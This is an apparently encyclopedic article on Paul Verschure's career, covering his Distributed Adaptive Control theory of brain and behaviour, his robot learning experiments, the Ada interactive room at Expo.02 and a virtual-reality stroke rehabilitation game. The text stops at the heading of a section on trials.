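# Paul Verschure: scientific career from Amsterdam to Barcelona, Nijmegen and Elche

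## Psychology in Amsterdam and the first robot models in Zurich and San Diego, to 1996

Paul F. M. J. Verschure, born in Hilversum in 1962, is a Dutch psychologist who builds robots and computer models to test theories of how brains control behaviour. He is a professor in Elche, Spain, and developed Distributed Adaptive Control (DAC), a theory that describes the mind and brain as a control system for a body acting in the world. DAC began in the early 1990s as a small neural network that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. Later versions arranged the control system in layers.

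Verschure studied psychology at the University of Amsterdam and graduated in 1988, according to Radboud University's *Paul Verschure appointed as professor of Neuroengineering*. In NeurotechEU's interview *From Curiosity to Neurotech*, Verschure recalled going over to computer science as a psychology student to learn programming, and having to catch up on mathematics. The attraction was neural networks, which are computer models made of simple units loosely patterned on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the results, and becomes active if the total is high enough. The network learns by changing its weights, so programmers don't have to write a rule for each case.

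Verschure joined the University of Zurich's AI Lab in 1991. Its head was Rolf Pfeifer, a computer scientist who became one of the best-known advocates of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body that acts in an environment. The university later awarded Verschure a doctorate for a thesis titled "The self-organization of adaptive behaviour"; Radboud University's notice does not include the year.

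### The argument with symbolic AI

Most AI researchers of the 1980s, and many cognitive psychologists, saw thinking as manipulating symbols. A programmer describes a situation as a set of objects with definite properties, finds general rules about such objects, and has the machine apply the rules to decide what to do. Allen Newell, a founder of AI, held that such a system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. If Newell was right, psychologists can study the mind much as they would study a program, without considering the brain that runs it.

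Verschure (1992), in *Taking Connectionism Seriously*, objected that the symbols in a program get their meaning from the programmer. A robot's program may contain a symbol for "wall" and a dozen correct rules about walls, but the programmer decided what counts as a wall. The robot's knowledge therefore rests on the programmer's experience and stays fixed when the world changes. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the symbol grounding problem.

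Neural networks seemed to offer a way out, but Verschure's paper mostly argues against that hope by criticizing NETtalk, a network that Terry Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had trained to read English aloud. NETtalk took in seven characters at a time and produced a set of articulatory features, such as "nasal" or "voiced", for the middle one. After training on 50,000 words, it pronounced 95% of them and 78% of new test words correctly. The layer of units between input and output excited people because its activity fell into two clusters that matched vowels and consonants, a distinction nobody had built into the network.

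Verschure counted how often each feature that the designers had used to code the sounds occurred in vowels and in consonants. Only 8 of the 24 features occurred in both, and most of those were much more common in one group. For example, "unvoiced" applied to twelve consonants and one vowel. People who knew phonetics had already put the distinction into the training data. This is a good argument against calling the vowel-consonant split a discovery, but a weaker one against NETtalk's ability to pronounce new words, which the coding of the sounds does not explain by itself.

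As a remedy, Verschure proposed asking how a system could acquire the knowledge it needs for a task by acting, instead of asking what that knowledge is. The model had to cover the whole path from sensing to movement, with realistic sensors and motors, in a changing world that no designer could fully describe in advance. Others were working along similar lines, including Rodney Brooks at MIT, who built robots out of simple loops running from sensors to motors. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence through Distributed Adaptive Control* (Moulin-Frier, Sanchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2017) contrasts Brooks's approach with the top-down tradition of symbolic AI. Verschure also started from such loops, but used them to start the learning process.

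### A robot that learns from its collisions

The kind of learning came from psychology. In classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov made famous, an animal learns to respond to a neutral signal that accompanies something that already triggers a response. Food makes a dog salivate, and if a bell regularly rings with the food, the dog will come to salivate at the bell alone. Psychologists call the food the unconditioned stimulus and the bell the conditioned stimulus. Verschure had published a neural model of this process with A. C. C. Coolen in 1991. In *The Distributed Adaptive Control Theory of the Mind and Brain*, Verschure dates DAC itself to the same year.

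Most existing computer models of conditioning gave the network a ready-made input for each stimulus, such as a bell, and guided learning with a reward signal broadcast to the whole network. In *Distributed Adaptive Control*, a review of the early work, Verschure (1998) rejected both assumptions. He argued that an animal first has to find out which patterns in its senses are worth telling apart. He also argued that each connection should change only according to the activity of the two units it joins, because there was no good evidence that brains broadcast the kind of error measure these models needed.

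The journal paper that introduced the first robot controller was by Verschure, Kröse and Pfeifer (1992), in *Distributed adaptive control*. The controller has a group of units for each sensor: C for collisions, T for targets and R for the range finder, which measures distance. A further group, M, drives the motors. At every time step the following happens:

1. The sensors set the activity of C, T and R. A range unit becomes more active as an obstacle gets closer.
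2. Fixed connections from C and T to M produce the reflexes. A collision on the left makes the robot turn right, and a target on the left makes it turn left, with the mirror image for the other side.
3. If C and T are active together, an inhibitory unit, I, suppresses the output of T, so that avoiding an obstacle takes priority over approaching a target.
4. The most active motor unit wins and the robot carries out its action. With no reflex active, the robot drives forward.
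5. The connections from R to C and T change, so that whatever the range finder registers during a reflex becomes linked to the units that set the reflex off.

In Pavlov's terms, the collision is the food, the turn is the salivation and the range reading is the bell. Unlike in Pavlov's experiment, nobody has specified in advance which of the many possible range readings will serve as the bell.

The starting point for step 5 was Hebb's rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb: strengthen a connection whenever the units at both ends are active together. The first robot experiments showed that this was not enough, since under the plain rule weights can only grow. The controller also needed a term that weakens connections in step with activity. Verschure noted in 1998 that the result resembles a rule known from the work of Erkki Oja, which in its standard form reads:

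Δw = η · y · (x − y · w)

Here w is the weight of one connection, Δw is the change in that weight, and η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. The activity of the sending unit (one range reading) is x, and that of the receiving unit (a collision unit) is y. The term η·y·x is the growth in Hebb's rule. Oja subtracts η·y²·w, which increases with the weight and so keeps it from growing without limit.

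The activity of the collision unit follows from a sum. Verschure and Voegtlin (1999), in *A bottom up approach towards the acquisition and expression of sequential representations*, give it for a later version of the controller. With the letters used above, and for a single unit, it comes to:

v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c

The input v is the weighted sum of the range readings plus c, the signal from the unit's own collision sensor. If v exceeds a threshold, y is 1; otherwise y is 0.

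An example with invented numbers shows how the collision sensor becomes unnecessary. Suppose a robot has three range units, pointing left, ahead and right. All weights start at 0, η is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5. The robot hits a wall on its left while the range units read 0.9, 0.3 and 0. The collision sensor supplies c = 1, which activates the collision unit, and the robot turns right by reflex. With y = 1, each weight moves a fifth of the way towards its range reading, to 0.18, 0.06 and 0. If the robot now got the same readings without touching anything, they would contribute only 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.18, well below the threshold.

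After four such collisions the weights are about 0.53, 0.18 and 0, and the weighted readings at the wall add up to 0.53 on their own. This is enough to activate the collision unit, but the robot is already touching the wall. A little further out, where the units read 0.8, 0.25 and 0, the sum is only 0.47, so the robot drives on and collides a fifth time. After that collision, the same readings give 0.53. On the next approach they activate the collision unit while c is still 0, the old fixed connection passes the signal to the motors, and the robot turns before it hits anything.

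The example also shows that the robot cannot learn that a danger has gone. Once range readings can activate the collision unit by themselves, y is 1 whether or not a collision would have followed, and the weights keep moving towards the current readings. In animals, associations can fade. If the food stops coming, the dog eventually stops salivating at the bell, which psychologists call extinction. In *Conditioning and Concept Formation in Embodied Agents*, Stewart and Wood rebuilt DAC's successor, DAC II, and put it through standard tests from the psychology of learning. It learned to recognise when it was near a wall, in a corner or in any corridor that was not very wide. It never lost an association once it had formed one, and it could not learn to respond to one width of corridor and ignore another. They tested a later model with a modified rule, but the arithmetic for the simpler rule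 also implies that associations would persist. DAC modelled how an association forms but left out much else that psychologists had found about conditioning.

Verschure had claimed to account for only part of the phenomenon. An animal that repeatedly hears a tone before a puff of air to the eye shows general signs of alarm within about 5 to 15 trials, but develops a well-timed blink only much later. The review links DAC's learned sensory patterns to the fast, general response.

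Verschure placed most emphasis on a behaviour that nobody had programmed. In a simulated world with targets behind holes in the walls, the robot was often alongside a wall when a target came within range, and it learned to associate that position with approaching. It soon followed any wall it met, wiggling along it as it alternated between approach and avoidance. The robot had no rule for following walls, though an observer would naturally describe it as having one, and it could not store a sequence of actions. At every step it reacted to what its sensors registered at that moment. Verschure concluded that a regularity in behaviour need not correspond to any regularity inside the system, and that symbolic descriptions may often belong only to the observer. In some surroundings, though, the habit was a problem, because early associations could dominate later ones and the robot would end up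 circling obstacles. DAC II was meant to correct this fault.

The complaint about NETtalk can also be made about DAC, since its designers chose the sensors, the reflexes and the priority of avoidance over approach. Verschure did not deny this. The built-in part, called the value scheme in the 1992 conference paper, stands for what an animal inherits, and it fits the robot only roughly to its world. What a range pattern comes to mean depends on where the robot has been. That seems a fair reply for a task as simple as avoiding walls. It is harder to say whether so little built-in structure could ever lead to language or reasoning. The paper's only suggestion on this point is that speech, too, is behaviour made up of many actions.

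### Khepera robots from Lausanne

All this work was still in simulation, and testing an argument about bodies in the real world required a physical robot. Robots were hard to get around 1990. In the NeurotechEU interview, Verschure credits Francesco Mondada and Jean-Daniel Nicoud, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), with providing access to early versions of the Khepera, a small educational robot, and says this was crucial for the experiments on embodied cognition.

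The Khepera is 55 millimetres across and 30 high, with two motor-driven wheels. Eight infrared sensors detect obstacles and light, six across the front half and two at the back. Each covers about 50 degrees. The simulated robot that Verschure and Voegtlin describe had much finer sensing, with 37 range units across its front and an angular resolution of 5 degrees in the middle. Mondada and Verschure reported on the move from simulation to hardware in 1993. According to Verschure's later account, DAC learned in the same way whichever distance sensors it had. This finding matters for the theory because, if the controller had worked only with one carefully chosen sensor, critics could have said that the designer had done the robot's learning for it.

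### La Jolla and the Salk Institute

In 1993 Verschure moved to the Neurosciences Institute in La Jolla, a part of San Diego, to work with its director, Gerald Edelman. Edelman had shared a Nobel Prize for research on antibodies and had since turned to the brain, where he applied an idea from immunology. The body produces an enormous variety of antibodies and multiplies those that happen to fit a new germ, rather than designing one for each.

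Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, argued that brains work by selection too. As a brain develops, its cells divide, move, connect and die in ways that genes do not fix in detail. This produces many different circuits, called neuronal groups, each made of hundreds to thousands of strongly connected cells. Experience then strengthens the connections of groups whose activity contributes to useful behaviour and weakens others. Constant two-way signalling between the brain's many maps of the world, which Edelman called reentry, coordinates the selected groups, so that the colour, shape and movement of an object are linked without a master map. Francis Crick and other prominent scientists criticised the theory, and Edelman answered that they had misunderstood selection.

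Selection requires some standard of what is useful, and Edelman called the inborn standards "values". One value in Darwin III, a simulated creature, amounted to a preference for seeing over not seeing. When light struck the centre of the eye, the model strengthened whichever connections had recently been active. Darwin III learned to track objects with its eye and reach for them with a jointed arm. Without the value networks, its behaviour never settled into any pattern.

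Edelman influenced DAC before the move to California. In 1992 Verschure took from him the idea of a value scheme and the argument that genes cannot hold enough information to give an animal ready-made knowledge. Both also worked by simulating a nervous system, giving it a body and observing what it did. By 1993 Edelman's group had such a body in NOMAD, a wheeled machine a metre high with a camera and a magnetic snout, steered by radio from a brain model on a supercomputer.

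The collaboration led to a 1995 paper by Verschure, Wray, Olaf Sporns, Giulio Tononi and Edelman, *Multilevel analysis of classical conditioning in a behaving real world artifact*. As its title indicates, it examined conditioning in a physical robot at more than one level of description. Verschure's 1998 review describes what is probably the same work, in which a version of DAC on a larger mobile robot sorted blocks by sight and different learning rules were compared on the task. "Value based" rules did rather poorly compared with DAC's own. If this is the same work, the experiments supported Edelman's general approach but counted against a mechanism that his group had made central to its machines. The review gives no figures for the comparison, and Verschure had designed the rule that did better.

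Verschure then moved from Edelman's institute to the Salk Institute, also in La Jolla, where he joined the computational neuroscience laboratory of Terry Sejnowski, the co-inventor of NETtalk.

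## The Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich, 1996 to 2005

Verschure went back to Zurich in 1996 to join the Institute of Neuroinformatics, a joint institute of the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, the city's federal institute of technology. By its own account, the institute began in 1995 and its mission is to find the principles by which brains work and build them into machines that can deal with the real world. Its founders, Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin, had studied the circuits of the cerebral cortex together in Oxford. Douglas, who had also built electronic versions of such circuits in California, worked with Verschure on both main projects of these years.

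Verschure was a group leader at the institute, according to his biography in Eng, Douglas and Verschure (2005), *An Interactive Space That Learns to Influence Human Behavior*. The biography dates his Zurich doctorate to 1992 and his Amsterdam degree to 1990, but Radboud University dates the Amsterdam degree to 1988.

Accounts of when SPECS began differ too. Radboud University traces it to a group that Verschure founded at the institute. *Synthetic, Perceptive, Emotive and Cognitive Systems Lab (SPECS-IBEC)*, a page from BIYSC, a Barcelona science programme for young people, dates SPECS to 2005 and calls Verschure a research professor of ICREA, the Catalan institution that pays for such posts. But ICREA's *Verschure, Paul FMJ* says the professorship started on 1 January 2006. The main Zurich papers on DAC and Ada name only the institute, not SPECS. The group most likely formed in Zurich and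 took the name SPECS around the time of the move to Barcelona.

### A robot that remembers routes

Psychologists have usually treated learning to perceive and learning to act as separate processes. In perceptual learning, an animal gets better at telling sensory patterns apart, whether or not they matter to it. In behavioural learning, rewards and punishments tie those patterns to actions. Researchers generally assumed that any influence between the two ran through the nervous system. In *Environmentally mediated synergy between perception and behaviour in mobile robots*, published in Nature, Verschure, Voegtlin and Douglas (2003) tested whether it could also run through the outside world. This is very hard to test in animals, because the experimenter would have to follow behaviour and nerve cells in detail at the same time. With a robot, the experimenter can record every movement and every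 connection weight.

The robot used a version of DAC with three layers. The reactive layer contained the reflexes and the adaptive layer did the conditioning. By now the learning rule worked by prediction: the adaptive layer calculated which sensory pattern to expect, and the weights changed according to the difference between the actual pattern and the expected one. The controller also measured how large that difference was:

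d = (1/N) · Σ |xⱼ / x_max − eⱼ / e_max|

Here N is the number of sensory units, xⱼ is the activity of unit j, and eⱼ is its expected activity. x_max and e_max are the largest values in the two patterns. Suppose three units read 0.9, 0.3 and 0 when the expected values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Dividing each pattern by its largest value gives 1, 0.33 and 0 for the actual activity and 1, 0.67 and 0 for the expected activity. Only the second unit differs, so d is 0.33 / 3, or 0.11. A running average of d, called D, shows how well the robot's perception fits what it has recently encountered.

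When D falls below a fixed threshold, the third layer, called contextual, switches on. It gives the robot something the first DAC robots lacked, a memory for sequences:

1. When a learned pattern prompts an action, the controller stores the pattern and the action as a pair in short-term memory, which holds the last 25 pairs in order.
2. When the robot reaches a target, the controller copies the whole series into long-term memory, which has room for 64 series.
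3. The controller keeps comparing the current pattern with the stored ones. If no reflex is active and the best match is close enough, the robot carries out the action stored with it.
4. The next pair in that series then gets a temporary advantage, so the robot tends to continue along the remembered route.

The contextual layer has no connection back to the adaptive layer, so if switching on the contextual layer changes what the adaptive layer learns, it must do so through the robot's movements.

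### How habits changed perception

The robots had to find as many targets as possible with as few collisions as possible. The researchers simulated 1,000 robots with the contextual layer enabled and 1,000 with it disabled, all starting from random positions. The targets gave off a signal for 2,000 time steps, then stopped for 5,000, during which the robots had to rely on what they had learned. The researchers then repeated the cycle.

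In both conditions the robots learned to avoid collisions. Early in the second cycle, the average D of the enabled robots fell below the threshold, and from then on they found considerably more targets per collision than the disabled ones. Other measures differed as well:

| Measure in simulation | Disabled | Enabled |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of weight changes | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Entropy of positions visited | 15.1 | 14.2 |
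| Entropy of sensory patterns met | 7.95 | 6.80 |
| Average number of oscillations of D around the threshold | 6.31 | 3.86 |

Entropy measures how widely and evenly something is spread over its possibilities. A robot that visited every position equally often would have scored 15.4, and one that followed only the shortest circuit between targets would have scored 11.2. If the unit is bits, as is usual, the drop from 15.1 to 14.2 is what would result from a robot visiting about half as many places. The enabled robots were still closer to the even spread than to the shortest circuit, so they had favourite routes but often left them. The weight changes shrank by only about 8%, but the difference was far too consistent to be due to chance.

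Verschure and colleagues attributed the results to what they called behavioural feedback. A robot that repeats successful routes meets fewer different sensory patterns. The adaptive layer learns from these patterns, and with fewer to fit, it predicts them better. D therefore stays low, which keeps the contextual layer switched on, and the robot goes on repeating its routes.

The team repeated the experiment with a real Khepera, fitted with a colour camera, in an arena with a yellow wall, coloured patches on the floor and lights as targets. With the contextual layer disabled, the robot learned to avoid the wall but mostly travelled along it, and reached the lights only by chance. With the layer enabled, it used the patches to find its way to the lights. The highest calculated probability of the robot going from one particular patch to another was 0.25 with the layer disabled and 0.75 with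 it enabled.

In a third condition, the researchers tested whether the continuing change in perception was useful by freezing the adaptive layer's weights at the values they had when an enabled robot stored its first route. These "static" robots could still store and repeat routes, but they performed much worse than the enabled ones, and their paths varied more. This supports the explanation, but freezing the weights also stops ordinary learning that might have helped on any path. A cleaner test would let the learning continue on sensory input recorded along another robot's path.

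In a companion paper of 2003, Verschure and P. Althaus asked how good the robot's choices were. They described foraging in terms of Bayesian decision theory, in which the best action is the one with the highest expected gain:

expected gain of action a = Σ p(sₙ | r) · G(a, sₙ)

Here p(sₙ | r) is the probability of situation sₙ given what the robot perceives (r), and G is the gain from taking action a in that situation. In Verschure's later summary, the contextual layer picks the optimal action by this standard. But G depends on which remembered routes led to which goals, so the robot makes the best use of its own experience, which may not include the best route.

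Verschure and colleagues proposed that brains exploit behavioural feedback too. They cited evidence that sensory input early in life shapes the sensory areas of the cortex. They also cited place cells in the hippocampus, which respond when an animal is in a particular spot. As the animal gains experience of a path, the area to which such a cell responds grows and shifts. Both findings fit the proposal, but neither tests it. The robot's designers had left out the internal connection between perceiving and planning, so the experiment could show that movement through the world is sufficient for one to influence the other. Brains have many such internal connections, and how much of the influence in an animal depends on movement instead remains an open question.

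### Ada, a room that worked like a robot

Until then, DAC had mainly controlled wheeled robots. For Expo.02, the Swiss national exhibition of 2002, the institute built an interactive room named Ada after the computing pioneer Ada Lovelace. Verschure led the project. The team thought of the room as a robot turned inside out, with visitors as its surroundings.

Eng, Bäbler and colleagues (*Ada*, 2002) gave scientific reasons for building Ada. Researchers had modelled many separate brain functions but knew little about how these combine in one working creature. Eng and colleagues hoped to learn this by constructing an artificial organism. They also wanted to know whether methods based on biology would work outside ordinary robots. Here they followed Allen Newell, who held that a generally intelligent system can take on anything as a task, although Verschure had argued against Newell's symbolic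 approach ten years earlier.

The project also had a public purpose. Before the exhibition, the team showed a prototype named Gulliver at Zurich's main station. In Swissinfo's *Intelligent "spaces" usher in Swiss Science Week*, Verschure said Ada should demonstrate that technology will one day be similar to us. He accepted that people can always abuse technology, but called the "whole fantasy about machines taking over the world" irrelevant and hoped Ada would teach tolerance.

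Ada was open in Neuchâtel from 15 May to 20 October 2002. It had 553,700 visitors and cost about 3.5 million US dollars, according to Delbrück, Eng and colleagues (2003) in *Ada*. The technical team of biologists, engineers and musicians grew to about 25 people, and more than 100 worked on the exhibit in all, including architects, artists and guides. Kynan Eng was responsible for making the parts work together. Douglas and Verschure shared a patent on the floor with Tobi Delbrück and two others. The two universities, Expo.02, the company Manor and two foundations funded the exhibit.

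The main room covered 160 square metres. Its floor had about 360 hexagonal tiles, each 66 centimetres wide, which sensed visitors' weight and could light up in any colour. Microphones in the ceiling located handclaps and picked out simple sounds such as the word "Ada", and swivelling cameras filmed individual visitors. The room responded with the floor lights, about 20 movable spotlights and a ring of 12 projectors. A program called Roboser composed music in real time from the sensor signals and the system's internal states. The tiles were too coarse to separate people standing close together, so the system sometimes tracked them only as a group.

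Visitors went through in groups of about 25. Eng, Mintz and Verschure (2005), in *Collective Human Behavior in Interactive Spaces*, describe a cycle of five to six minutes with six modes:

- **Sleep** (about 35 seconds): the room was blue and quiet until visitors made enough noise.
- **Wake** (24 seconds): the lights turned bright yellow and the music grew louder.
- **Explore** (103 seconds): white tiles flashed near visitors. Those who kept following them got a ring of pulsating tiles, a spotlight and their own picture on the screens.
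- **Group** (33 seconds): light signals tried to draw visitors to a chosen place.
- **Game** (64 seconds): visitors chased a lit tile that bounced across the floor.
- **End** (35 seconds): red waves moved across the floor towards the exit.

In the design, the system chose its behaviour so as to maximise a quantity that the team called "happiness":

H = f(gs, gr, gi)

The first term, gs, stood for a steady flow of visitors who kept moving, gr for how well the system had tracked them, and gi for successful interactions. Games counted more towards gi than simple responses did. In practice, because of the crowds, the modes came in a fixed order and visitors affected only their timing. Simulated neurons handled the top level of control, while conventional software ran the sensors and lights.

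The learning experiment took place in Group mode. Eng and colleagues used DAC's two lower layers to discover which signals would draw people into a corner they normally avoided. The eight possible signals were a single flashing tile or a streak of light running towards the corner, each in red, green, blue or white. The system tracked the visitor who had responded best in Explore mode. Movement towards the corner served as a pleasant stimulus and movement away as an unpleasant one. The system repeated a signal if it worked and otherwise tried another at random. The level of crowding in the room was the conditioned stimulus, so the system could in principle learn different signals for different crowds.

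The team compared 19 groups that saw the learned signals with 18 that saw none and 11 that always saw a white streak. The learned signals did not significantly shift the crowd's average position, apparently because some visitors followed them while others stayed where they were. But they increased activity within five tiles of the target, significantly more than elsewhere on the floor and more than the white streak did. In a typical run, the system settled on a flashing blue tile after nine groups.

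DAC could therefore learn a new kind of task, at least in a simple form. The result does not show that the room needed to keep learning, because a flashing blue tile shown to every group might have worked as well. The researchers also did not test whether matching the signal to the size of the crowd made a difference.

Ada was among the five most popular of more than 60 attractions, according to the exhibition's surveys. On a scale from 1 to 10, the 86 people who filled in a questionnaire under normal conditions gave an average of 7.1 for liking Ada, but only 4.6 for feeling that it was a kind of creature. Visitors in groups of about 15 gave higher creature ratings.

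Eng and colleagues also disabled parts of the room. When they made the sound barely audible, visitors rated the room's hearing lower, although the microphones had not changed. Visitors' general opinions, including whether Ada was a creature, did not change significantly in any of these tests, an awkward result for a project meant to study how parts combine into an organism.

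## The SPECS laboratory in Barcelona, 2006 to 2021

Verschure held an ICREA research professorship from 1 January 2006 to 1 December 2021. ICREA's professors work at other institutions, so Verschure could change hosts and keep the post. The first host was Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. Verschure ran SPECS there and directed the Center of Autonomous Systems and Neurorobotics, according to ICREA's *Paul Verschure*, a profile that ICREA revised from year to year. An undated speaker page on VideoLectures, *Paul Verschure*, also lists him as director of the university's Institute of Audio-Visual Studies.

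In 2017 SPECS moved to the Institute for Bioengineering of Catalonia (IBEC), also in Barcelona. IBEC announced the move the week it happened, in an undated notice. The move must have been before September, because Parc Científic de Barcelona's *Nobel Laureate is special guest speaker at IBEC event* (2017) describes a lecture by the neuroscientist Edvard Moser on 4 September to mark it.

SPECS had about 25 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in 2016, including physicists, psychologists, engineers and biologists. ICREA's profiles put the team at more than 30 in 2018 and more than 20 in 2021. In 2016 the group had three lines of work: computer models of the brain, robots and avatars that gave those models bodies, and applications meant to improve people's lives. The later profiles list seven lines of work, with neurorehabilitation and education as separate fields.

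### DAC with four layers

The DAC robot of 2003 had three layers of control. The mature theory counts the body as a fourth and starts from the question of where goals come from. In *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014) illustrate goal-directed behaviour with a standard experiment. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then pair that food with nausea. A rat acting from habit would still press the lever, but rats are able to hold back, which suggests that they act on what they expect the lever to bring and whether they still want it. Symbolic AI can describe such behaviour, but only after a programmer has written in the goals, whereas DAC is meant to explain how they arise.

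Verschure and his co-authors treat the brain as a control system that uses action to keep the body in balance with the world. To decide how to act, an animal has to work out why it needs to act, what it needs, and where and when it can find it. They call this the H4W problem, for "how" and the four Ws. The presence of other animals and people adds a fifth W, "who", because they have intentions of their own.

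The somatic layer is the body, with its sensors, needs and muscles or motors. Above it, the reactive layer contains reflexes grouped into behaviour systems. Each system regulates one need by comparing the current level of a variable with a target level, as a thermostat does with temperature. For example, being near home serves security, and being in open space serves exploration.

As an invented example of how these systems compete, suppose a robot in the open has a security level of 0.2 and an exploration level of 0.5, both with a target of 0.7. If the largest shortfall wins, the robot heads home. A further regulator, which the theory calls allostatic, can change the targets. If energy is low and the only food is in the open, it might lower the security target to 0.3. The shortfall in security is then 0.1, compared with 0.2 for exploration, so the robot stays out.

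The adaptive layer handles conditioning. It learns which patterns from senses that work at a distance, such as vision, matter, and links them to actions using the values that the reactive layer supplies. It works over intervals of up to about a second, the range of most conditioning. Verschure and his co-authors trace this limit to the learning circuits of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps time movements.

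Longer plans need the contextual layer, which stores sequences of perceptions and actions, as in the 2003 robot. In the mature version, each stored sequence also carries a label for the goal it led to and for whether the outcome was good or bad. How much a remembered step influences the next choice depends on how well it matches what the agent perceives now, whether the step before it has just been active, how far away the goal is, and how good or bad the outcome was. Such a controller could in principle behave like the rat, because once food has a bad label, the lever-pressing sequence loses influence without further practice at the lever.

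Three columns run through all the layers, one each for the world, the self and action. The table combines the layers and columns in simplified form:

| Layer | World | Self | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Relations between situations | Goals and autobiographical memory | Plans |
| Adaptive | Learned sensory patterns | Values attached to them | Learned choice of action |
| Reactive | Signals that trigger reflexes | Drives and their regulation | Reflexes |
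| Somatic | Sensors | Bodily needs | Muscles or motors |

### One robot's progress through the layers

In 2015 Maffei and colleagues at SPECS built a version of DAC called DAC-X, whose layers consisted of models of particular brain structures, and used it to control a robot that collected items and brought them home. Oscar Guerrero Rosado and Verschure later summarised the experiment in a proposal to use DAC to run a recycling plant.

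In the first trials the robot relied on its reflexes. Models of brainstem structures steered it away from obstacles and towards visible targets, and a model of the hypothalamus kept track of its needs. The robot wandered over much of the arena and collected little. After a few trials, the adaptive layer's model of the cerebellum had linked visual landmarks on the floor to suitable responses. The robot now covered less ground, took shorter paths and collected more. By the late trials it drove in mostly straight lines from home to the target and back, using a map of the arena formed by its hippocampus model and goal locations stored in its prefrontal cortex model.

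The theory predicts this order, because the adaptive layer learns from experience provided by the reflexes, and the contextual layer stores the results. However, improvement over time is weaker evidence than a comparison with one layer switched off, as in the 2003 experiment. It also does not show whether a rat's brain divides the work in the same way.

### A candidate standard model of the mind

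In 2017 Verschure proposed DAC as a standard model of the human mind, a shared framework like the one physicists have for particles. He started from Allen Newell's thirteen criteria for a unified theory of cognition, which include flexible behaviour, operation in real time, use of language, a sense of self, and a plausible origin in evolution. Newell had set them about 25 years earlier, but no such theory had won general acceptance, which Verschure blamed on too little attention to bodies, surroundings and learning.

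He regrouped Newell's criteria into two levels of performance. At the first level, an agent pursues goals by itself in a complex physical environment. At the second, it does so among other agents, using symbols and language. A candidate theory must also be biologically plausible and run on resources comparable to those of a living system.

Verschure supported DAC on the first level mainly with foraging robots, and on the second with humanoid robots that interacted with people. With Lallée and others at SPECS, he had given the humanoids drives to engage socially and to seek knowledge, ways of modelling another agent's mind, and an autobiographical memory organised around the five Ws. He acknowledged that this had worked only in restricted tasks with a single human. He argued that a robot that could take on any task would need a form of consciousness, the subject of a theory he had published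 in 2016.

In the same paper, Verschure criticises two rival approaches. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, needed enormous amounts of human-labelled data. Bayesian causal models could learn from a few examples, but only because their designers had built in knowledge of physics and psychology. In his view, neither explained how an agent gets its first knowledge. The complaint about labels applies better to image classifiers than to the game-playing networks he also discusses, which learn from the score. It is weaker now, because large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. DAC also has built-in reflexes and needs, though these are much simpler than a theory of physics.

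Moulin-Frier and colleagues compared DAC with a wider range of systems. The well-known cognitive architectures Soar (Newell's own candidate) and ACT-R break a task into symbolic parts. Behaviour-based robots, such as those of Brooks, correspond only to DAC's somatic and reactive layers. Deep Q-Learning, which learned Atari games from screen pixels, corresponds to the adaptive layer. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, adds planning, which belongs to the contextual layer.

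DAC does not specify how each part works inside, so a deep network could serve as its adaptive layer. This makes DAC convenient for organizing AI research, but since nearly every system would fit, the fit is little evidence for DAC. One consequential difference from most machine learning is that a DAC agent derives reward from several bodily variables that may conflict, rather than receiving it as a single number from outside.

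Verschure wrote the revised benchmark himself and did not test Soar or ACT-R on it, so the 2017 paper makes a case for DAC without showing that it outperforms them. IBEC calls DAC a standard in AI and behaviour-based robotics, but gives no evidence of wide use outside SPECS. Stewart and Wood's outside test covered only the early DAC II.

### The Rehabilitation Gaming System

SPECS also applied its ideas about the brain to stroke. A stroke destroys brain tissue, and recovery depends on other areas taking over the lost functions. *Neurorehabilitation using the virtual reality based Rehabilitation Gaming System* (Cameirão, Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues, 2010) describes a therapy meant to encourage this.

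The main idea comes from mirror neurons, cells that are active both when an animal makes a purposeful movement and when it watches another make it. If the human brain has such cells, watching an arm move might stimulate the circuits for arm movement even in a patient who can barely move the arm. The designers chose a first-person view because people mostly see their own movements that way. They also drew on an old psychological finding that people perform best when they are neither bored nor overwhelmed.

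The patient sits at a table in front of a screen, wearing coloured patches on the wrists and elbows. A camera tracks the patches, and two virtual arms on the screen copy the patient's movements. In the game, called Spheroids, balls fly towards the patient, who earns points by intercepting them. Before every session the patient reaches for numbered dots on the table, so that the system can set a starting difficulty from the speed, range and delay of each arm's movements.

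During play the system adjusts the difficulty after every ten balls:

1. If the patient has intercepted more than 70%, difficulty goes up by 10%.
2. If the patient has intercepted fewer than 50%, difficulty goes down by 5%.
3. Otherwise it stays the same.

It does this for each arm separately, so the weak arm can get slow, widely spaced balls while the good arm gets fast ones.

To turn a level of difficulty into actual balls, the researchers needed to know what made the game hard. They had 12 patients and 10 healthy people play with random combinations of four speeds, four intervals, four widths of spread and four ball sizes, 256 combinations in all. Size made no significant difference. For the other three they fitted this equation:

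difficulty = m₀ + m₁·I + m₂·S + m₃·R + m₄·I·S + m₅·I·R + m₆·S·R + m₇·I² + m₈·S² + m₉·R²

Here I is the interval between balls, S their speed and R the spread, and the m values are weights estimated from the data. The products allow for combined effects, such as a fast ball being harder to catch when the next one follows immediately. The equation accounted for about 37% of the variation in results for the healthy players and 39% for the patients' good arms.

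Nine other patients and ten healthy people then tried the adaptive game for 20 minutes. With the weak arm, patients reached on average 52% of the difficulty they reached with the good one. In the healthy group, the two arms were almost equal, at 99%. Scores were nearly the same for both arms in both groups, so the adjustment had worked as designed.

The researchers also compared reaching on a real table with reaching on a virtual one. The weak arm moved at 50% of the good arm's speed on the real table and 66% on the virtual one. Cameirão and colleagues found no significant difference between the two and concluded that the deficit carried over to the virtual task, but with nine patients they could easily have missed a real difference. Eight of the nine said they enjoyed the task. The study validated the game's way of adapting but did not measure recovery, so the benefit to patients was left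 for later trials.

### Evidence from trials

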